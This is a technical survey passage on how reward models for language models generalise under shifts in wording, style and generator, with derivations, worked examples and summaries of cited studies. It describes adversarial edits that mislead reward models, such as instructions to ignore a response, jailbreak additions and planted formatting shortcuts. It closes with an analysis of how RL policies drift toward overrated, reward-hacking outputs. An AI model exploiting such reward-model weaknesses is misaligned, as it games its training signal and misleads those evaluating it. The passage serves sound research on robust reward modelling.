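$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle.$$

The brackets stand for the inner product, which for lists of a given size is largest when they point in the same direction. An implicit reward model's log-ratio splits into a sum with one term for each token $y_k$, given the tokens $y_{<k}$ before it:

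$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The language model computes these probabilities by comparing its representation of the text so far with a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. "Yes" and "certainly" have different weights, so what an implicit model learns about one may not carry over to the other.

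### One training step

Suppose training changes only the weights and leaves the representations alone. A step on a training pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$ changes the explicit score of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}} = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives the wrong choice. The score of an unseen response rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Suppose "certainly" has an inner product of 0.8 with "yes" and 0.1 with "no", and "nope" has the reverse. A step that favours "yes" over "no" then raises the score of "certainly" by $0.7\,\eta g$ and lowers that of "nope" by the same amount, although neither word was in the training pair.

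For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response and a token in the training responses:

$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}} \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+) \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y^+_{<l}} \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-) \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y^-_{<l}} \rangle \Big].$$

The inner products now compare the text before each token, and the coefficient $\rho$ can reverse their effect. For a new token $\bar y_k$ and a token $v_l$ of a training response $v$, it is

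$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<l}).$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's place, and the last is larger when the model makes similar predictions in both places. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match and often negative when they differ, especially if each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. Probabilities must sum to 1, so making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly".

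This example illustrates the result with one-word responses. In the training pair, "yes" is preferred to "no". Suppose that for both the training prompt and the new one, the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "no" 30%, "certainly" 20% and "nope" 10%, and that the prompts' representations have an inner product of 1. The last column is in units of $\eta g \beta^2$.

| New response | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Change in score |
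|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| "no" | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| "certainly" | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| "nope" | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The gap between "yes" and "no" grows by 2. "Certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is better.

### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the probabilities are. Their theorem assumes fixed representations, a small enough learning rate, and single-token responses in both training and testing. It also assumes that both kinds of model can rank the training pairs perfectly, that the implicit model's reference is its own starting point, and that none of the test responses appears as a response in the training data.

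Under these conditions, both models learn to rank all the training pairs correctly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. The chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so when the loss subtracts one log-probability from the other, the terms involving all other tokens cancel. Training therefore never changes the weights of an unseen token, and every test pair is a tie.

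One set of weights separates chosen from rejected training responses by the widest margin, and the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that those weights rank correctly. The explicit model does well if the language model represents "certainly" much like "yes", but the theorem guarantees little if the language model represents unseen words haphazardly.

The theorem doesn't cover longer responses. After the first token, the preceding text usually differs between the chosen and rejected responses, so the cancellation fails and the weights of unseen tokens do change. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary training, which updates the representations, or ordinary paraphrases, which reuse many words from the training data.

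Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, prove a companion result about new prompts, also for implicit rewards with one-token responses and fixed representations. In their analysis, a training pair's influence on a new pair is proportional to the similarity of the two prompts times a factor for shared responses. The factor is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, and 0 if all four tokens differ. They show that, with enough data, the model probably ranks responses to new prompts correctly if the prompts come from the same clusters as in training and each cluster keeps its responses.

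The two theorems suggest that an implicit model handles new prompts better than new response words. They don't compare prompt shift with response shift, though, because Im and Li draw their new prompts from the training distribution. The simplified form of their guarantee is also weak, since it limits the error rate to less than 100% only with more than five billion examples per cluster, but the paper has a tighter version.

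### Agreeing in other words

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no", and labelled the ones that agree as better. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and updated the representations as well as the weights.

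Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, on training prompts and new prompts. The researchers then replaced the agreeing responses with "My response would be certainly" or "My response would be absolutely", and the disagreeing ones with "I lean toward not really" or "I lean toward nope". Explicit models remained 100% accurate. The accuracy of implicit models fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones, so using new prompts of the same kind made almost no difference.

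The coefficients may explain why accuracy is 2%, far below the 50% in the theorem. For example, a reward model could be trained for one step to prefer "A truthful reply is yes" over "My judgement: no", and then compare "My response would be certainly" with "I lean toward nope". This example treats each word as one token and considers only the first and last words.

All four responses begin right after a prompt, so the text before their first words is similar. The training step makes "A" more likely as a first word and "My" less likely, but "My" also begins the better of the two new responses. If the prompts have an inner product of 1, this shifts the gap between the new responses by 1 unit in favor of the worse one.

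At the end, "certainly" is in a similar position to "yes", and "nope" is in a similar position to "no". Suppose these positions have the same probabilities as in the table, and the inner product is 1 between matching positions and 0 between the others. Making "yes" more likely then lowers "certainly" by 0.3 units, and making "no" less likely raises "nope" by 0.1. The gap has now moved 1.4 units towards the worse response. A full calculation would include the middle words and the real similarities, but training repeats steps like this for 50 passes through the data.

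The 2% is probably due largely to an unlucky choice of words. "My" opens both of the paraphrased agreements and two of the four rejected training responses, but none of the chosen ones. The first effect would have helped a paraphrase that opened with "A". The experiment shows that new wording can reverse an implicit model's ranking, but a typical paraphrase should do less harm.

For the explicit models, the researchers tested the explanation directly by computing the widest-margin weights from the original responses, using the language models' representations before any reward training. These weights ranked the paraphrased pairs correctly in every case for the instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for the others. The starting models already represented agreement in a way that also applied to new wording.

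### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary preference data, using six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model three times as an explicit reward model and three times as an implicit one, on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each test used 200 pairs.

In three of the tests, GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The prompts stayed the same, so these tests measure response shift. The mathematics and code tests change both the prompts and the responses. These tests come from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics pairs.

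| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased responses | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French responses | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish responses | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The researchers conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. Explicit models were more accurate on all three reworded sets, but they also started more than 10 points ahead. Averaged over the three sets, explicit models lost 8.7 points and implicit models lost 4.4.

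The results for paraphrasing alone support the conclusion better. Both kinds of model lost between 6 and 7 points, which was 26% of the explicit models' advantage over random scoring and 46% of the implicit models'. Translation instead hurt explicit models more, with a loss of 9 to 11 points compared with about 3 for implicit models.

This seems odd, because a translation shares far fewer words with the original than a paraphrase does. The coefficients may explain it. A synonym could fill the same place as the original word, so raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. French words are improbable in English sentences, and vice versa, so the coefficient between a French word and an English word is close to zero. Translation may therefore erase much of what the implicit model learned about words without reversing it. The implicit model can also still use names, numbers and formatting,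 which survive translation.

Differences of a few points on these tests may also be due to chance. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 3 points. The paper's error margins are smaller because they reflect variation between repeated training runs, not the choice of test pairs.

### Why explicit models still lose accuracy

An explicit model that judged only meaning would score a paraphrase the same as the original, so the 6.5-point loss needs an explanation. Labels that became wrong when a paraphrase changed the meaning can explain some of it. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found one that changed the meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly wrong. Even if each of those 9 reversed the label of a different pair, independently of the model's own errors, they would account for only about 2 points.

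However, the check only covers meaning, and people also prefer some responses for their style. If GPT-4.1 rewrites a clear answer and a clumsy one into equally smooth prose, it preserves the meaning of both but removes part of the reason for the label. The two responses are then closer in quality and harder for any reward model to rank, so 6.5 points is probably an overestimate of the effect of unfamiliar wording.

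The translated sets extend LeVine and colleagues' finding to newer models. LeVine and colleagues' small explicit model lost 6.6 points when they translated only the summaries, and the newer, larger models lost somewhat more on general chat. But Razin and colleagues didn't translate the prompts alone, so we can't tell from their results whether changing the responses lowers accuracy more than changing the prompts. They note that other work, including the reWordBench benchmark, has also found that explicit models lose accuracy on reworded inputs.

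Their data on score gaps don't show whether confidence stays high when accuracy falls, so they can't be used to judge calibration. The explicit models' average gap was 1.01 standard deviations on the original responses and 0.98 on the reworded ones, but the researchers measured each gap relative to the spread of scores on the same test set. If every score shrank towards the average, confidence would fall but this measure would stay the same.

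### When the subject changes too

On mathematics and code, the explicit models averaged 62.1% accuracy, 13.1 points below their result on the original chat responses. The implicit models averaged 72.0%, 7.4 points above theirs. An unfamiliar subject is unlikely to make a reward model more accurate, so the test sets must differ in difficulty, and the size of either change is weak evidence about shift. Comparing the two kinds of model is more useful because both were evaluated on the same tests. The implicit models did much better than the explicit models on RewardBench mathematics and code, and matched them on RewardMATH.

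The researchers leave the reason for this advantage to future work. Still, sensitivity to particular words doesn't make an implicit model worse on every kind of new data.

Razin and colleagues then trained the same six language models on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs. Both kinds of reward model scored about 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, explicit models scored 98.8% and implicit models 51.5%. They treat the move between datasets as a change of wording within one subject. The gap between explicit and implicit models is the largest in their realistic tests, but the two datasets were collected separately, and other differences between them may contribute. The models trained on mathematics were of little use for chat. Both kinds scored between 43% and 49% on the original, paraphrased and translated chat responses.

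Other tests make it less likely that some unrelated feature of implicit models causes the gap. An implicit model's score depends on every token of the response, while an explicit model normally uses only the representation at the end. The researchers built explicit models that averaged the representations of all the tokens, and implicit models without a reference model, and the pattern remained. They also trained a reward model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is good, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This score doesn't use the probability of the response's own words. The model's accuracy fell from 71.4% on the original chat responses to 66.6% on the reworded ones, where an ordinary explicit model is about as accurate.

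One experiment tested whether having to learn to write good answers makes implicit models perform worse. It used a puzzle whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Each prompt describes a network of ten points, and a correct answer is a round trip that visits every point once. The implicit model picked the correct answer in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it failed to write any correct answers.

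In an earlier study, *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained implicit reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. They describe the results as close to 50% and suggest that responses of unusual length or vocabulary made the models' probabilities unreliable. But when each of three language models was trained separately on three chat datasets, five of the nine resulting accuracies on RewardBench's chat pairs were below 20%. These models had learned something that made them usually prefer the wrong response on the new data, as in the agreement experiment. The prompts, responses and labelling rules all changed together, so wording is only one of the possible causes.

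### The vocabulary of a new generator

Language models differ enough in their word choice for this to matter. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, two responses from the same model averaged 0.66, and two from different models averaged 0.50. A classifier could identify which model wrote a response 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

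Even the first token was enough for an accuracy of around 50%. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to use phrases such as "Based on the text". These differences are a particular risk for implicit reward models, because every response starts in the same place, straight after the prompt. If rejected training responses often began with a phrase that the new generator often uses, an implicit model may give good answers lower scores because of their opening words.

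If two responses begin with the same word, that word's effect on their scores cancels when they are compared, as other shared errors do. But if the old model and the new one begin their responses differently, the opening words can determine which model scores higher.

For an explicit model, new wording alone probably causes a smaller drop than the 6.5 points in the paraphrase test. GPT-4.1's paraphrases deliberately avoid the original words, whereas a new generator reuses many of them, and even two answers from one generator differ in wording. The estimate might be too low for a reward model with a narrower training set than UltraFeedback, which contains answers from many models.

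A new company's model does not always bring new wording, since two models trained on the same synthetic data may write alike. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with chance at 50%.

A developer can test a reward model's sensitivity to wording by paraphrasing held-out responses and scoring them again, but this would miss much of what changes when a different model generates the responses. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every response, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original model 91.4% of the time. With one-paragraph summaries, the figure was 58.1%. The models therefore also differed in what they included and how much detail they gave, and a reward model can misjudge those differences even if wording doesn't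 affect its scores.

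## Formatting, length and style

Generators also differ in how long their answers are, how much formatting they use, how sure they sound and how readily they agree with the user. In preference data, the better response often has more of one of these features. A reward model can then lower its training loss by rewarding the feature itself instead of quality, which researchers call learning a shortcut. The shortcut fails when a new generator produces the feature without the quality that went with it in the training data.

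### How a shortcut forms and fails

Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of training pairs. On half the pairs, the reward model also has strong evidence about quality, such as an obvious mistake in one answer, and this evidence alone is right 90% of the time. On the other half, the evidence is weak and right only 60% of the time. Suppose also that length and the other evidence are independent once we know which answer is better.

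In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add. Strong evidence contributes $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$, weak evidence $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and length $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. In a reward model that minimises its loss, length therefore outweighs weak evidence but not strong evidence. The new generator in the last column pads good and bad answers alike, so the longer answer wins only 50% of its pairs.

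| | Training data | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with strong evidence | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with weak evidence | 70% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 78% |
| Overall accuracy if the model ignored length | 75% | 75% |

A reward model that uses length is 5 points more accurate on the training data than one that ignores it, but 5 points less accurate on the new generator's responses. Its confidence falls by only 2 points between the two while its accuracy falls by 10, and something similar probably happened when LeVine and colleagues translated summaries.

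With either generator, this reward model is right on 95% of the pairs whose longer answer is better and 45% of the pairs whose shorter answer is better. It would score 45% on a test of only the second kind, even if every pair came from the training distribution. Many tests of style bias have this form. A low score on them shows that the model uses a shortcut, but it doesn't measure a loss caused by shift.

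New prompts can break the link too, for example if new users want brief answers.

### Planting a shortcut

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) created shortcuts on purpose in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in that the one labelled better had the formatting. Before the addition, a Llama 3 reward model preferred the bold version in 57.5% of test pairs and the list version in 51.0%. Planting bold text in 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised the preference for bold to 88.0%. The same proportion of planted lists raised the preference for lists to 77.5%.

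Such a small number of examples is probably enough because the planted responses differ only in format. The model can lower its loss on them only by scoring the format, and no other pair in the data contradicts that preference. The test pairs also had identical content, so the experiment measures a preference for the format, not a loss of accuracy.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, measured the loss directly, using flattery. They added "Yes, you are right." to some responses in HelpSteer3 and controlled how often the phrase was added to the better response in a pair. They then tested an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to every worse response.

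| Training pairs with the phrase | Share with the phrase on the better response | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |

Response shift caused this loss, because the experimenters knew the original link and reversed it. The loss reached 6.7 points when 80% of training pairs contained the phrase. At 40% it was 1.8 points, no more than the 2.2 points lost when 40% of pairs had the phrase with no link to quality. In the last row the phrase usually marked the worse response during training, so adding it to worse responses made the test easier.

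### Twenty-eight edits to a familiar benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (March 2025) tested how leading reward models handle edits that should not change which response is better. They made 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench and tested seven explicit reward models and three language models that choose between two responses. Like LeVine and colleagues, they edited existing text and did not use a second generator.

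The edits are controlled (following a template), naturalistic (such as typos and paraphrases) or targeted (at code, mathematics or safety). With every edit and model weighted equally, accuracy fell by about 9 points for both controlled and naturalistic edits and about 19 for targeted ones. Without two adversarial code edits, the drop for targeted edits is also about 9 points.

According to the paper's appendix, eight edits change only the prompt, five change only the responses and fifteen change both. The table gives approximate averages across models.

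| Part edited | Edit | Drop in accuracy (points) | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Put it into a letter-shifting cipher (two versions) | 22 and 26 | No, but unnatural |
| Prompt | Insert the better response and an instruction to ignore it (two versions) | 11 and 17 | Yes |
| Prompt | Add a "jailbreak" that urges the model to answer harmful requests (four versions) | 2 to 20 | Yes |
| Responses | Shorten variable names and remove spaces in code | 5 | No |
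| Responses | Add the comment "bad" to each line of both programs | 2 | No |
| Responses | Swap the answer formats of right and wrong mathematical solutions | 10 | Partly |
| Responses | Mark correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" | 59 | Yes |
| Responses | Append each program to the other, where it never runs | 48 | Yes |
| Both | Paraphrase | 12 | No |
| Both | Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 30 | No, but rare |
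| Both | Add typos (five versions) | 3 to 7 | No |

The two largest drops in accuracy came from edits to the responses, but both edits insert misleading material into code. The other three response edits lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, compared with 16 for the eight prompt edits. Ciphers on the prompt lowered accuracy more than swapped formats in the responses, which is the opposite of LeVine and colleagues' ordering. The comparison is rough because the ciphers covered all of RewardBench, while the response edits covered only Python or mathematics.

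Scrambling the prompts hurt performance only modestly in LeVine and colleagues' test, perhaps because a good summary can be recognized without its source. RewardBench also includes safety pairs, where the request determines whether a refusal is the better response. Under one cipher, GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 19%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so without a readable prompt, something in the responses usually led it to choose the worse response.

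The answer format in RewardBench's mathematics pairs is the clearest natural example of a shortcut. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics lowered Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones. Not every model relied on the format. The accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model went from 94% to 95%.

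After this swap, a format that had always marked the right answer always marks the wrong one. A new generator that boxed every answer would make the format uninformative rather than misleading, so the loss would probably be smaller.

### Training for consistent scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They used human ratings from HelpSteer2 and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

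$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The second term penalises any difference between the two scores, and $\alpha = 10$ sets its weight. The table shows accuracy before and after the benchmark's edits, with the drop in points in brackets.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9) |
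| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8) |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between responses, the drop in accuracy almost halved. More than half of that improvement came from the new model being 4.2 points less accurate on the original pairs, and the rest from it being 3.6 points more accurate on the edited ones. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both, so its smaller drop is no reason to prefer it.

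On Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrasing unexpectedly barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the drop from all other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Penalising differences between paraphrases may discourage reliance on surface features in general. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples instead helped less, with a drop of 12.9 points. Paraphrasing prompts also worked less well in early experiments.

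### Length

The direction of length bias varies between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words. OpenAssistant's reward model, which LeVine and colleagues tested, was near chance on the original pairs but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. The experiment shows a bias in each model, but it does not show whether distribution shift reduces accuracy, because it does not compare these results with accuracy on the model's own training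 distribution.

Correlations between length and score can be misleading. Across all the responses in RewardBench 2, the OpenAssistant model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across five models, including that one. A correlation across prompts includes differences between prompts, which cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also notes that part of the link between length and score is legitimate, because it reflects real information in longer answers.

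The training data may not show an obvious cause of length bias. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a reward model whose preferred training examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707).

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used human votes to test how length affects reward models. They collected 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voter on 32.8% of pairs on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

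This is a large bias, but the researchers selected pairs on which a preference for length fails, so the result is little evidence about shift. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on these pairs. Liu and colleagues raised the average to 50.8% by editing the models' output layers, and some of that gain could come from overcorrection.

### Lists and Markdown

*RM-Bench* separates style from content more carefully. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has three correct and three incorrect responses, written as concise text, detailed plain text and detailed Markdown. "Hard accuracy" covers the comparisons in which the correct response has the simpler style. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when style favored the incorrect response.

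The five models in Liu and colleagues' study averaged 52.5% hard accuracy. They averaged 84.7% on safety but only 26.1% on chat, perhaps because a refusal is easy to recognise in any style. These results again show a bias on pairs chosen to expose it. Comparing these pairs with pairs in matching styles on the same benchmark could also show how much the change of style lowers accuracy.

Reward models can have very strong preferences for particular formats. Zhang and colleagues removed a given format, such as bold or lists, from responses and compared the two versions. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an explicit reward model, preferred the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the list version in 68.5%. Zephyr, an implicit model, preferred the bold version in only 37.5% and had no preference about lists.

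A reward model can be right to strongly prefer one format. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train many Skywork reward models. When only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and found that reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. People who judged the same rewrites chose lists about as often. On short questions like these, the models had learned a preference their users shared, and it would become an error only where people prefer prose.

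### Expressed confidence

Reward models also favour answers that sound certain. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) appended a confidence score from 0 to 10 to responses in RewardBench and added an instruction to the prompt asking for the score. Given two otherwise identical copies of a response, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an explicit reward model, preferred the one with high confidence in 97% of cases for good responses and 87% for bad ones. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, an implicit reward model, did so in about 60% of cases for both.

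Researchers gave the better response a low confidence score and the worse one a high score. Accuracy fell from 92% to 41% for ArmoRM and from 75% to 64% for Tulu. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the models lost accuracy on unfamiliar input. But the researchers changed the prompts as well as the responses, and they assigned the scores adversarially. If a generator were confident mainly when it was right, the same bias toward high confidence would be helpful.

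Ordinary hedging has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers and left the wrong ones direct. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average across five reward models. All five also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, though a user would want the reverse. The risk is greater when only one answer in a pair is hedged, because much of the penalty should cancel within each pair if a new generator hedges every answer.

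### Flattery and agreement

What the user says can mislead a reward model, even if the responses stay the same. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model scored the right option highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Only the prompt changed here, so this is a large loss from prompt shift, although the suggestions were adversarial. Starting with questions the model got right exaggerates the drop a little, because some of those answers had scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. The OpenAssistant model had the highest figure, but agreement with the user may not be the main cause. Without a suggestion, it had chosen the right answer every time, but when the user suggested that answer, it chose it only 60% of the time. Almost any addition to the prompt may have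 disrupted its ranking.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattering responses rather than opinionated prompts. Their reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but often on different questions, so they disagreed with the majority of people on about 41% of pairs.

### Which features do the most damage?

No study has changed all these features by comparable amounts and measured the loss on a new generator. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to a common scale. They tested five features on the same four reward models and compared the results with human judgements. The models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time on vague answers and unnecessary jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists.

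The low disagreement figure for lists is less reassuring than it looks, because if models and people each chose the list 89.5% of the time, independently of one another, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The comparison does support the conclusion that vagueness and jargon mislead these models more than lists do, since people liked vague and jargon-heavy responses much less than the models did, but it doesn't show how length, lists and flattery rank against one another.

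Misleading confidence scores lowered ArmoRM's accuracy by 51 points, but that test was adversarial and also changed the prompts. The planted flattery test gives the cleanest estimate of loss from a broken link, up to 6.7 points, but it covered only one short phrase. Swapping answer formats caused an average loss of about 10 points and a worst case of 23. These figures can't be used to rank the features, because each depends on how strongly the researchers changed the text. The order also varies with the model and the test set, and Liu and colleagues found that different corrections worked best on different benchmarks.

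Fein and colleagues also studied overall style, using responses from 24 language models. They measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing compared with that of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring them suggests that how typical a response is of one language model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and at most 16%. Overall style therefore seems to matter much less than the adversarial tests of single features suggest, at least before anyone optimises against the reward model.

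A developer can estimate how much of the accuracy lost on a new generator comes from one shortcut. To do this for length, the developer splits the old test pairs by whether the longer answer was better and measures accuracy in each group. In the worked example, accuracy is 95% when the longer answer is better and 45% when it isn't, so if the share of pairs where the longer answer is better falls from 70% to 50%, the predicted loss is 10 points. If the measured loss is 12 points, length can explain most of it.

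About 200 labelled pairs from the new generator would be enough to estimate the longer answers' win rate to within 7 percentage points and the predicted loss to within 3.5. The same method works for lists or hedging, but the separate estimates shouldn't be added, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

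## Policies trained against the reward model

Training a policy against a reward model leads it to produce more responses that the reward model overrates. LeVine and colleagues' translated and scrambled summaries weren't selected for high reward, and neither are answers from a generator that hasn't been trained against the reward model, so tests on them can't show how accurate the reward model would be during reinforcement learning.

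### How training selects overrated responses

In each round of training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above the average for that prompt more probable and the others less probable. An overrated response gets the same boost as an accurately rated one with the same score. The next round samples from the updated policy, so overrated responses appear and get boosted more often.

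Suppose 60% of a policy's responses are good and score 2, and 38% are poor and score 0. The remaining 2% are poor in a way that the reward model overrates, such as citing invented sources, and they score 4. The reward model ranks a good response above a poor one 95% of the time, because only 2 in every 40 poor responses outscore the good ones, but the top-scoring 2% of all responses are poor.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that best balances score and penalty comes from multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the table, a good response has quality 1 and a poor one has quality 0.

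| Policy | Good | Poor | Overrated | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) | 75.1% | 6.4% | 18.5% | 2.24 | 0.75 |
| Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) | 35.3% | 0.4% | 64.3% | 3.28 | 0.35 |

With the strong penalty, training improves the policy. With the weak one, the score rises further but quality falls below its starting point. Accuracy on a test set of responses from the original policy would be 95% in every row, because neither the reward model nor the test set has changed. On pairs from the trained policies, accuracy falls to 26% with the strong penalty and below 1% with the weak one. An unrelated generator that wrote the overrated kind of response twice as often, in place of ordinary poor ones, would lower accuracy only to 90%.

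Random checks find such an error slowly. Fifty random responses from the original policy would include one overrated response on average, but fifty drawn from the top-scoring 2% would all be overrated.

### Which errors gain probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which wrongly scored responses become more common. In their simplest case, the policy answers a single prompt and learns about each response separately. If $z_y$ is the unnormalised log-probability of response $y$ and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score, then training changes $z_y$ at the rate

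$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

A response therefore gains fastest when it is already common and scores well above average. If each kind of response in the example above counts as a single response, the good one starts with a rate of $0.60 \times 0.72 \approx 0.43$ and the overrated one with $0.02 \times 2.72 \approx 0.05$. The good response gains faster at first, and quality rises. As it becomes dominant, the average score approaches 2 and the good response's rate shrinks towards zero. The overrated response still scores about 2 points above average, so it keeps gaining, slowly at first because it is rare. If the average passes 2, the good response scores below average and training starts to make it less common.

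Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall at a middling score for an arbitrarily long time if the top-scoring response is rare enough at the start of training. In the example, the stall helps because the good response has the middling score. But a short training run can then look safe when a longer one would not be.

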